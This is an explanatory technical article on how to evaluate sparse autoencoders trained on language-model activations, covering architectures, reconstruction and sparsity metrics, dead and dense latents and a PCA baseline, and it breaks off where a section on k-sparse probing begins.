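# How to Evaluate a Sparse Autoencoder: Reconstruction, Sparsity, Absorption, Probing and Concept-Removal Scores Read Together

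## What a sparse autoencoder is and why its quality is hard to measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as French text or the name of a city, so a researcher can tell what the model represents at a given point in a text. Measuring how close a dictionary comes to this ideal is hard because nobody has a list of the directions it should contain.

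### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. SAE researchers most often use activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much SAE evaluation, each residual stream activation has 2,304 entries.

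The individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a model encodes many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, each concept has its own fixed direction, and only a few concepts are active on any one input. Directions that outnumber the dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere, but the interference stays small when few are active together. If this is right, each activation is a sum of a few directions, and an SAE is meant to identify which ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the model stored some of its information in another way.

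A feature is a property that the model represents. A latent is one unit of the SAE's code, and it may or may not match a feature. Many papers use "feature" for both, which is unfortunate because an evaluation has to establish whether the two match.

### Encoder, decoder and training loss

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the paper behind the standard suite of SAE evaluations, write the basic SAE in three lines:

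$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first line is the encoder. For each latent, it takes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation $x$, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative results with zero. A latent fires when its value in $h$ is above zero, and the SAE's L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a direction (a column of $W_D$), and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a bias.

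The third line is the loss that training minimises. Its first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent values (their L1 norm), and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. L0 would be a more natural penalty, but it is a count, so it changes in jumps and gives ordinary training no gradient to follow. Without a further constraint on the L1 penalty, training could halve every latent value and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. The usual remedy is to fix the decoder directions at length 1.

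A small example shows the loss at work. Take an activation with two entries, $x = (3, 4)$, and an SAE with three latents, whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder use the same three directions with biases of −3.5, −4.5 and −0.1, and let the decoder bias be zero. The encoder then computes:

- latent 1: 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0
- latent 2: 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0
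- latent 3: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 = 4.9

Only latent 3 fires, so L0 on this token is 1. The reconstruction is 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92). It differs from the activation by (0.06, 0.08), a squared error of 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.98 and the total loss is 0.99.

The SAE could have reconstructed the activation exactly by giving latent 3 a value of 5, but the loss would then have been 1.00. Because of the L1 penalty, the loss is lowest when the latent is slightly below its correct value. For a single latent whose correct value is $m$, the minimum is at $m - \lambda/2$, as long as that is above zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this effect shrinkage and give a more extreme example, where $\lambda = 1$ and a latent whose correct value is 1 ends up at 1/2.

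### The architectures that evaluations compare

The SAE above is the ReLU SAE, the oldest of the seven designs in the SAEBench comparison. Most of the others are meant to remove the side effects of the L1 penalty or to control sparsity more directly.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the Gated SAE, which splits the encoder into two parts. One part determines whether a latent fires and the other how strongly, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. P-annealing keeps the basic network and changes the penalty during training. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) penalise the sum of $h_i^p$, starting at $p = 1$ (the ordinary L1 penalty) and lowering $p$ to 0.2 by the end. At 0.2, a latent with value 1 adds 1 to the sum and one with value 4.9 adds only about 1.4, so the penalty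 comes close to a count of active latents.

The JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on L0 itself and estimate the missing gradient from values close to the threshold.

A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty, because it keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest. BatchTopK instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one such SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the code for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

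TopK and BatchTopK let the researcher choose the sparsity in advance. With the four penalty-based designs (ReLU, Gated, P-anneal and JumpReLU), the researcher can only adjust $\lambda$ and measure the resulting L0, which makes it harder to compare SAEs at the same sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues point out that, for this reason, an earlier evaluation of JumpReLU SAEs compared dictionaries with significantly different sparsity.

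The Matryoshka SAE changes what the dictionary has to reconstruct. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of nested sizes $\mathcal{M} = \{m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n\}$, the last of which is the full width, and add up the reconstruction losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - (h_{0:m} W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{0:m} + b^{\mathrm{dec}})\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

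Here $h_{0:m}$ means the first $m$ latents, $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{0:m}$ holds their decoder directions as rows, and the last term is a small extra loss that revives latents that never fire. If the three-latent SAE above had nested sizes of 1 and 3, latent 1 would have to reconstruct every activation alone and also contribute to the full reconstruction. To do this tolerably, it would need a direction that helps on many tokens. Early latents therefore tend to represent general concepts such as "punctuation mark", and later ones can represent special cases such as "comma". The version in SAEBench combines this loss with the BatchTopK rule.

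### Why there is no direct test

A researcher can count a classifier's mistakes when it sorts photographs of cats and dogs, but cannot check an SAE's dictionary the same way, because the true features of a language model are unknown. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) announced the first version of *SAEBench*, they wrote that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

A useless dictionary can score well on the training loss, so the loss alone can't measure an SAE's quality. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) gives the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, which could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly. It would have a separate latent for every activation the model ever produces, and each latent would fire only on its own activation. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table and wouldn't show what any two sentences have in common.

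Real SAEs fail in the same way, but less severely. Suppose that in the example above the model really stores two features, "red" along (1, 0) and "triangle" along (0, 1), and that the token describes a red triangle. The correct code uses latents 1 and 2, and its loss is 1.38 even with optimal shrinkage. The code that uses only latent 3, which now stands for "red triangle", has a loss of 0.99. Training therefore favours the combined latent, although the model represents colour and shape separately. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition, and their paper on Matryoshka SAEs describes two related problems. In feature splitting, a latent for punctuation marks is replaced by separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, a general latent survives but fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers.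 All three make the code sparser with little or no loss of reconstruction accuracy, so a lower training loss may be a sign of these problems.

In some settings, researchers know part of what an SAE should find. Karvonen and colleagues, in the board-game paper, trained SAEs on models that predict moves in chess and Othello games. In chess, a researcher can list in advance what the model plausibly keeps track of, such as "there is a knight on F3". Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 such properties. For each property, the researchers found the single latent that detects it best, measured by F1 (a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses), and then averaged the scores over all properties. This is a much more direct test than reconstruction error. It still depends on the researchers' own ideas of which properties matter, as they acknowledge, and it does not carry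 over to language models, because nobody can write such a list for them. Synthetic data with planted features goes further, since all the features are known, but it has the same drawback.

For language models, researchers therefore have only proxies, which are scores that should rise with the quality of the dictionary but do not measure it directly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the most common scores, Chanin (2026) argues that progress on SAEs comes from small comparisons. Someone changes the penalty or the activation function and shows a gain on a proxy, and later work builds on the winner. If the proxy is unreliable, researchers put effort into changes that are not improvements and miss real ones.

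### Linear probes and zero ablation

Several of the proxies use the same two tools. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect a labelled concept in a vector $v$. In the usual form, logistic regression, the probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}$$

and predicts that the concept is present when $p$ exceeds one half. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ on examples with known labels, and the probe's accuracy on fresh examples shows how well a weighted sum of the entries reveals the concept. The chess model illustrates this. Its training text consisted of lists of moves and contained no picture of the board, but a linear probe on its activations can recover the position of the pieces.

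SAE evaluations use probes in two ways. A probe on the activations finds a direction $w$ for a concept, which can stand in for the unknown feature direction. A probe on the latents shows whether the SAE's code still contains the concept and how many latents are needed to detect it. Both need labels, so they only cover concepts that someone has annotated. A successful probe also does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

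Zero ablation addresses that last point. The researcher sets something to zero and observes what gets worse. Zeroing a whole activation deletes everything the model holds for that token at that layer, which gives a floor against which to judge reconstructions. Zeroing a latent is a much finer cut. It removes that latent's direction, multiplied by its value, from the reconstruction. Since the reconstruction was imperfect to begin with, Karvonen and colleagues usually add the original error $x - \hat{x}$ back afterwards. For a set $L$ of ablated latents the edited activation is then

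$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in L} h_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. Only the chosen latents make a difference, and a poor reconstruction elsewhere does not contaminate the result. In the example, ablating latent 3 leaves (0.06, 0.08), the part of the activation that the SAE had missed.

Zeroing latents is a demanding test of whether a concept is represented by only a few of them. Pushing a few important latents up or down can change a model's behaviour even when many others carry the same concept, but zeroing removes the concept only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it.

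### SAEBench

SAEBench collects the main proxies in one software package. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led the project within the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars research training programme. Thirteen others co-wrote the paper, including David Chanin, who later audited the scores themselves. A beta version came out in December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025. Karvonen and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They complained that most work on new SAEs reported only whether reconstruction had improved at a given sparsity.

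The project also includes over 200 SAEs trained for comparison. They cover the seven architectures at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with six target L0 values between 20 and 640. Each takes activations from one middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. All of them were trained on the same data in the same order, so differences in training data cannot explain differences between their scores.

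The evaluations fall into four groups. Reconstruction scores measure how faithfully the SAE preserves the model's activations and behaviour. Concept detection covers sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a labelled concept, and the absorption score. For interpretability, a language model describes a latent and then tries to predict from that description where the latent fires. Disentanglement scores test whether an evaluator can remove or change one concept without disturbing others. This group contains spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP), an unlearning test in which the evaluator tries to suppress a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, and RAVEL, which edits single facts about cities and people.

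The documentation for SAE Bench, the current package, lists the following running times for SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using one RTX 3090 graphics card. Setup is done only once, regardless of how many SAEs are evaluated.

| Evaluation | Group | Minutes per SAE | Setup minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 and loss recovered | Reconstruction | 9 | 0 |
| Sparse probing | Concept detection | 3 | 15 |
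| Sparse probing (sae-probes version) | Concept detection | 5 | 25 |
| Absorption | Concept detection | 26 | 33 |
| Automated interpretability | Interpretability | 9 | 0 |
| SCR | Disentanglement | 6 | 22 |
| TPP | Disentanglement | 2 | 5 |
| RAVEL | Disentanglement | 45 | 45 |
| Unlearning | Disentanglement | 10 | 33 |
| Total (as published, from unrounded times) | | 115 | 177 |

The paper gives inconsistent running times: 65 minutes per SAE plus 107 minutes of setup in its text, but 110 plus 152 in its table. Both figures differ by 45 minutes, exactly the time RAVEL takes, so the text apparently leaves that test out. The higher figures are better for planning. The package has since added the sae-probes version of sparse probing, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

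One SAE is rarely enough, though, because many of the scores change with sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 alongside comparable baselines. Four SAEs, at L0 values of 20, 40, 80 and 160, would take a little over ten and a half hours including setup. The project publishes baseline results, so the evaluator doesn't have to run the baselines too.

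Karvonen and colleagues do not average an SAE's scores into a single number. Users want different things from an SAE. One may need accurate reconstructions, while another may need latents that a human can interpret. The scores also differ in scale and noise, so any formula for combining them would need weights that nobody can justify, and those weights would often determine the ranking. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, reconstruct slightly worse than some rivals but do better on most disentanglement scores, so their rank would depend on how much each group of scores counted. In a later audit, Chanin concludes that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. This strengthens the case against averaging, because a combined score would have carried the faults of both metrics into every ranking based on it.

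## Measuring reconstruction and sparsity

An evaluator usually starts with reconstruction and sparsity, because measuring them requires only the SAE, the language model and some text, not labelled concepts. Among the reconstruction scores, mean squared error and explained variance compare activations with their reconstructions, while loss recovered and KL divergence compare the model's predictions before and after the reconstructions replace the activations. Sparsity is usually measured by one number, L0. These scores have little noise. In Chanin's audit, mean squared error separated SAEs more clearly and consistently than any other score in SAEBench. However, each of these scores can still be misleading in a different way.

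### Mean squared error and explained variance

Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation were twice as long, an equally good SAE would have four times the MSE, so an MSE of 50 means nothing by itself. Evaluators therefore divide it by the total variance, which is the error they would get by always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

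$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the mean activation. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that FVU can also exceed 1, when the reconstructions are further from the activations than the mean is. Explained variance is then negative.

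Both scores depend on the size of an error, regardless of whether the model uses the direction in which it occurs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a group of directions that account for a substantial part of the residual stream's length but have little direct effect on the next-token prediction. An SAE gains explained variance by reconstructing them, but loses almost none for an error in a direction that the model relies on if activations are small along that direction.

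### When one direction dominates the variance

In many language models, a few entries of the activation take on enormous values at a few token positions, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show what these massive activations do to explained variance. They look at the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which activations vary most. In the middle layers of the models they studied, PC1 accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the total variance. If $w_1$ is its share, the FVU splits into two parts:

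$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first part is close to zero. The second part covers everything else the activation represents, but its weight is tiny. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888 and the SAE misses 33% of the variance outside PC1. The overall FVU is 0.00112 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, so a researcher can report an explained variance of 99.96%.

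The table below gives Delisle and Tan's results for nine models. Each SAE has 64 active latents per token and four times as many latents as the activation has entries. The last column gives the increase in the model's loss, in nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms), when reconstructions replace the activations.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Explained variance | Explained variance outside PC1 | Loss increase (nats) |
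|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 88.7% | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 85.1% | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 77.4% | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% | 0.089 |
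| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

Explained variance is a poor guide across models. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest figure in the table and also the smallest loss increase. The figure outside PC1 is more honest, but it doesn't track the loss across models either, as Pythia-70M shows. (The models also split text into tokens differently, so even the last column allows only a rough comparison.)

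The distortion can also hide a difference between two SAEs for the same model. Delisle and Tan trained a second set of SAEs on activations with the PC1 component removed, then added that component back after reconstruction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the loss increase by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. Explained variance outside PC1 rose from 67% to 78%, but total explained variance rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%.

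Not every dictionary has this problem. Delisle and Tan compared the two versions of FVU for publicly released SAEs. For Gemma Scope, Google's collection for the Gemma 2 models, FVU outside PC1 was typically 2 to 5% higher than overall FVU. It was about twice the overall FVU for Gemma Scope's successor, Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times the overall FVU for Qwen Scope, a collection for Qwen models. The check requires only one extra projection, so anyone who reports explained variance for a new model should also report it outside PC1.

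### Loss recovered

Loss recovered measures reconstruction by its effect on the model. The evaluator runs the model on ordinary text three times and records its cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. Karvonen and colleagues define the score as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace them. The score is 1 if the reconstruction does no damage and 0 if it is as bad as deleting the activation.

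Suppose $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is 2.4 nats, $H_0$ is 12.0 and $H^*$ is 2.6. The score is then (2.6 − 12.0) / (2.4 − 12.0) = 9.4 / 9.6, or about 0.98. Even with this near-perfect score, the loss is 0.2 nats higher, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 18% on average (as a geometric mean). This may be a large loss of capability.

The score looks so good because zero ablation severely damages the model's predictions. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the ablated model in the example does worse than blind guessing. Zero ablation removes information, but it also gives the later layers an input they never received in training. Massive activations probably add to the damage. When Delisle and Tan replaced just the PC1 part of each activation with its average, the loss of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.6 to 8.4 nats. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant,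 it rose only from 3.0 to 3.2.

A very high $H_0$ squeezes the useful scores into a narrow range. In the example, an SAE that did half the damage would score 0.99, and one that did twice the damage would score 0.96. The scores differ by only 0.03, even though the second SAE does four times as much damage as the first. With a lower baseline of 4.4 nats, the same two SAEs would score 0.95 and 0.80.

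The compression doesn't change rankings as long as the model, layer and text stay the same, because $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ and $H_0$ are then the same for every SAE. But it makes scores from different models or layers incomparable, and it makes mediocre SAEs look excellent. Reporting the loss increase $H^* - H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ as well addresses this.

### Loss as training compute, and KL divergence

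A loss increase in nats is still hard to judge. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed converting it into the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss from scratch. Their SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 had a loss recovered of 98.2%, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The compute figure gives a much better idea of how much the reconstructions were missing.

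The conversion needs a curve that relates compute to loss for similar models. Suppose each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.1 nats in the invented example. The increase of 0.2 nats then cancels the gain from two doublings, so the model with the SAE performs like one trained with a quarter of the original's compute. OpenAI had such a curve for its own models, but outside researchers often don't, which limits their use of the method.

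Cross-entropy has a blind spot of its own, because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the original model gives that token a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives 0.4 and 0.1. If the reconstruction swaps the two alternatives, the loss is exactly the same, though the model now predicts something different. Errors can also cancel across tokens, if the reconstruction happens to help on some and hurt on others. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids both problems by comparing the whole distribution $P$ of the original model with the distribution $Q$ that the reconstruction produces:

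$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

In the example of the swapped alternatives, the divergence is 0.42 nats. It is zero only if the predictions are identical. It can be put on the same scale as loss recovered, where zero ablation scores 0, by computing $1 - D_{\mathrm{SAE}}/D_0$, where $D_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ and $D_0$ are the divergences under reconstruction and under zero ablation. The rescaled version has the same compression problem, so the raw divergence is more informative.

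Inferring KL divergence and the increase in loss from MSE alone is risky. When Gao and colleagues varied only the dictionary size and held L0 fixed, MSE predicted both well, following a power law. But the relationship changed with the architecture, since TopK SAEs increased the loss less than other designs did at the same MSE. It also broke down when the researchers let a trained TopK SAE use many more latents than in training, which made MSE substantially worse but affected the loss less.

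### What the reconstruction leaves out

The remaining error is more than random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used a linear map to predict a large fraction of the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$. They could also predict the length of a large SAE's error on a given token from the error of a smaller SAE, so both tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

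The part of the error that the linear map fails to predict still raises the model's loss in proportion to its length. It is also harder to train an SAE on this part than on the linearly predictable part. Engels and colleagues take this as a sign that it contains fewer features that still lack a latent. If so, a wider dictionary would not remove all of the error. Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by fitting formulas for how MSE falls with compute and dictionary size. The formulas fitted much better with a constant added for error that never disappears, perhaps because activations contain some unstructured noise.

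The reconstruction error also affects other evaluations. Tests that ablate latents usually add this error back, so any concept information in it remains available to the model or the probe, no matter which latents the evaluator deletes.

### Settings that change the scores

SAEBench measures reconstruction and sparsity on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in contexts of 128 tokens. It computes loss recovered on 3,200 sequences (about 410,000 tokens) and sparsity on 32,000 (about 4.1 million tokens). It excludes beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens because some released SAEs, including Gemma Scope, were not trained on them.

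Excluding the first position can change explained variance greatly, because massive activations often sit at the start of the text. When Delisle and Tan did this in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of variance along PC1 fell from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%, so this exclusion does not work for every model. For the Qwen Scope SAEs, they instead removed the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. The FVU outside PC1 had been roughly 100 to 200 times the overall FVU, and after the removal the two were almost equal.

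Normalisation can also change reconstruction scores. Karvonen and colleagues divide all activations by a single constant during training and fold it back into the SAE's weights afterwards. This constant changes the MSE but cancels out of explained variance. Gao and colleagues instead rescale each activation separately to length 1, which gives every token equal weight, so the massive activations no longer dominate. Delisle and Tan evaluated the same GPT-2 dictionary from OpenAI with and without this rescaling. The FVU outside PC1 was 10.9 times the overall FVU on the original activations, but 1.03 times after rescaling. An explained variance is therefore very hard to interpret without knowing how the activations were normalised.

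Reconstruction and sparsity scores also depend on the evaluation text. The SAEs in SAEBench were trained on The Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text, in contexts of 1,024 tokens. In a test on web passages of up to 128 tokens, latents for things rare on the web may hardly fire, and behaviour that appears only later in a context goes untested. To compare a new SAE with a published result, an evaluator should use the original settings or evaluate both SAEs again under the same conditions.

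### What an average L0 hides

Averaging over tokens hides a lot. It helps to write L0 as a sum over latents:

$$L_0 = \sum_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires. Very different sets of frequencies can add up to the same total. Suppose that two SAEs both have an L0 of 50. In one, all the latents are rare. In the other, 100 latents fire on 30% of tokens each and contribute 30 of the 50, which leaves only 20 active latents per token for everything more specific.

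The number of active latents can also vary between tokens, which a histogram of active latents per token will show. Even in a TopK SAE, where this number is fixed, the latents may represent very different things from one token to another, and detecting that requires examining the decoder directions. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, the 1.4% of tokens with the largest activations used 63 of their 64 latents on directions that at least partly overlapped with PC1, while other tokens used about three. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even ordinary tokens used 27. An L0 of 64 therefore overstates how many latents are available to describe a token's content.

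**Dead latents.** A latent that never fires adds nothing to L0, so L0 doesn't show whether much of a dictionary is useless. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. With better initialisation and an extra loss term to revive dead latents, only 7% were dead even in the SAE with 16 million latents. Using a smaller sample of tokens overstates the death rate, because a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has about a two-in-three chance of not firing in SAEBench's 4.1 million.

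Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why the problem varies so much between models. With identical settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, but over 70% died on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. The reason lies in the mean activation $\mu$. Before training, when the biases are zero, the encoder computes for each latent

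$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token, and if the mean is large, it outweighs the second term, which depends on the input. Latents with a strongly negative first term then never fire, and those with a strongly positive one fire on every token. A latent that never fires receives no gradient, so training has difficulty getting it to fire.

Simon and colleagues measure the danger with $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive that, in a test on 100,000 tokens, a fraction of about $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$ of latents, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, are dead from the start because ReLU returns zero on every token. This fraction is practically zero at $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39%, and many more latents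 die in a TopK SAE because they never reach the top $k$. Subtracting the mean before training reduced the initial share of dead latents on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

Dead latents are usually avoidable in SAEs trained on language models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents for every language model they tried. An evaluator should still check for them, because the nominal width can be misleading. If 70% of the latents in a 32,000-latent dictionary are dead, its real width is 9,600, and it should be compared with dictionaries of that size.

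Many SAEs contain latents that fire on 10 to 50% of tokens. These dense latents are hard to interpret from the text they fire on, and Karvonen and colleagues list uninterpretable high-frequency latents among the problems an SAE can have despite a good reconstruction score. SAEBench therefore also reports the percentage of latents that fire very often. It is less clear whether a high percentage is a fault of the SAE.

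Sun and colleagues tested what causes dense latents in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, counting a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The cause is therefore in the model's activations. Dense latents also persisted with longer training.

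Sun and colleagues also assigned functions to some dense latents. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words with a particular first letter. One pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. Dense latents often come in such pairs, with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value is never negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

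This is good evidence against treating every dense latent as a defect, but it applies to the directions the latents cover together, and individual latents may still be arbitrary. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each SAE reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, but most latents partly aligned with PC1 had no counterpart in the other SAE. An evaluator should report the share of dense latents and look at the ones that activate most often before drawing conclusions.

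### The PCA baseline

Principal component analysis (PCA) shows why neither reconstruction nor L0 is informative without the other. PCA rotates the activation into a new set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variance each one accounts for. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues fit PCA on 200 million activations and treat every component as a latent. A rotation loses no information, so the reconstruction is perfect, and explained variance and loss recovered are both 1. But nearly every component is non-zero on every token, so L0 is close to the model's dimension, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. At the other extreme, a dictionary whose latents never fire has an L0 of 0, and if its decoder bias equals the mean activation, its explained variance is also 0.

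A fair comparison of SAEs and PCA gives both methods the same number of coefficients. Delisle and Tan used 64 coefficients and measured the error outside PC1. On Gemma-2-2B, the 64 next-largest principal components left 52% of the variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token reduced this to 43%, and the SAE left 21%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 59%, 47% and 32%. The SAEs therefore describe the activations more compactly than PCA does.

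Part of this advantage comes from the SAE's larger dictionary, however. The Gemma SAE's 64 active latents come from 9,216, while PCA has only about 2,300 components. Gao and colleagues note that a larger dictionary makes a low MSE easier to achieve, so researchers need to report width as well as L0. They therefore usually plot reconstruction against L0 for SAEs of the same width. In SAEBench's plot, BatchTopK reconstructs best and ReLU worst at L0 values below 100. Karvonen and colleagues consider a good curve necessary but not sufficient, since a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having found the model's features.

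## Measuring whether latents match concepts people can name

SAEBench tests in two ways whether latents match recognisable concepts. Sparse probing takes a concept, such as "this text is in French", and searches the dictionary for latents that detect it. In automated interpretability, a language model tries to describe what makes a given latent fire.

### How k-sparse probing works

An ordinary linear probe on an SAE's code can draw on every latent in the dictionary. It could reach high accuracy by adding up thousands of weak hints, which would reveal little about any single latent. In k-sparse probing, the probe may use only $k$ latents. Karvonen and colleagues run it in SAEBench as follows:

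1. Take 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts with yes-or-no labels for the concept, and cut each text to 128 tokens.
2. Encode the activation of every token with the SAE, then average each latent's value over the tokens of the text, ignoring padding. Each text is now a single vector with one entry per latent.
3. For each latent, subtract its mean over the negative training texts from its mean over the positive ones. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences.
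4. Fit a logistic regression to those $k$ numbers.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test texts.

They do this for $k$ = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on $k$ = 1, because a dictionary is easiest for a person to use if each concept has its own latent. The SAE is trained without the labels, so if one of its latents detects the concept well, the SAE learned that concept without supervision.

The final score is an average over 35 tasks from five datasets. These contain biographies labelled by profession, Amazon reviews labelled by product category and sentiment, European Parliament texts labelled by language, GitHub files labelled by programming language, and news articles labelled by topic. Each task is to distinguish one class from the others, for example nurses from all other professions.

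The accuracy means little without a baseline. Karvonen and colleagues applied the procedure to individual entries of the residual stream in Gemma-2-2B and got 0.65. Every SAE did significantly better, but this baseline is easy to beat because superposition makes single entries poor detectors. In Chanin's audit, a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents scored 0.72 at $k$ = 1 and 0.85 at $k$ = 5.

### What a gap between k = 1 and k = 5 suggests

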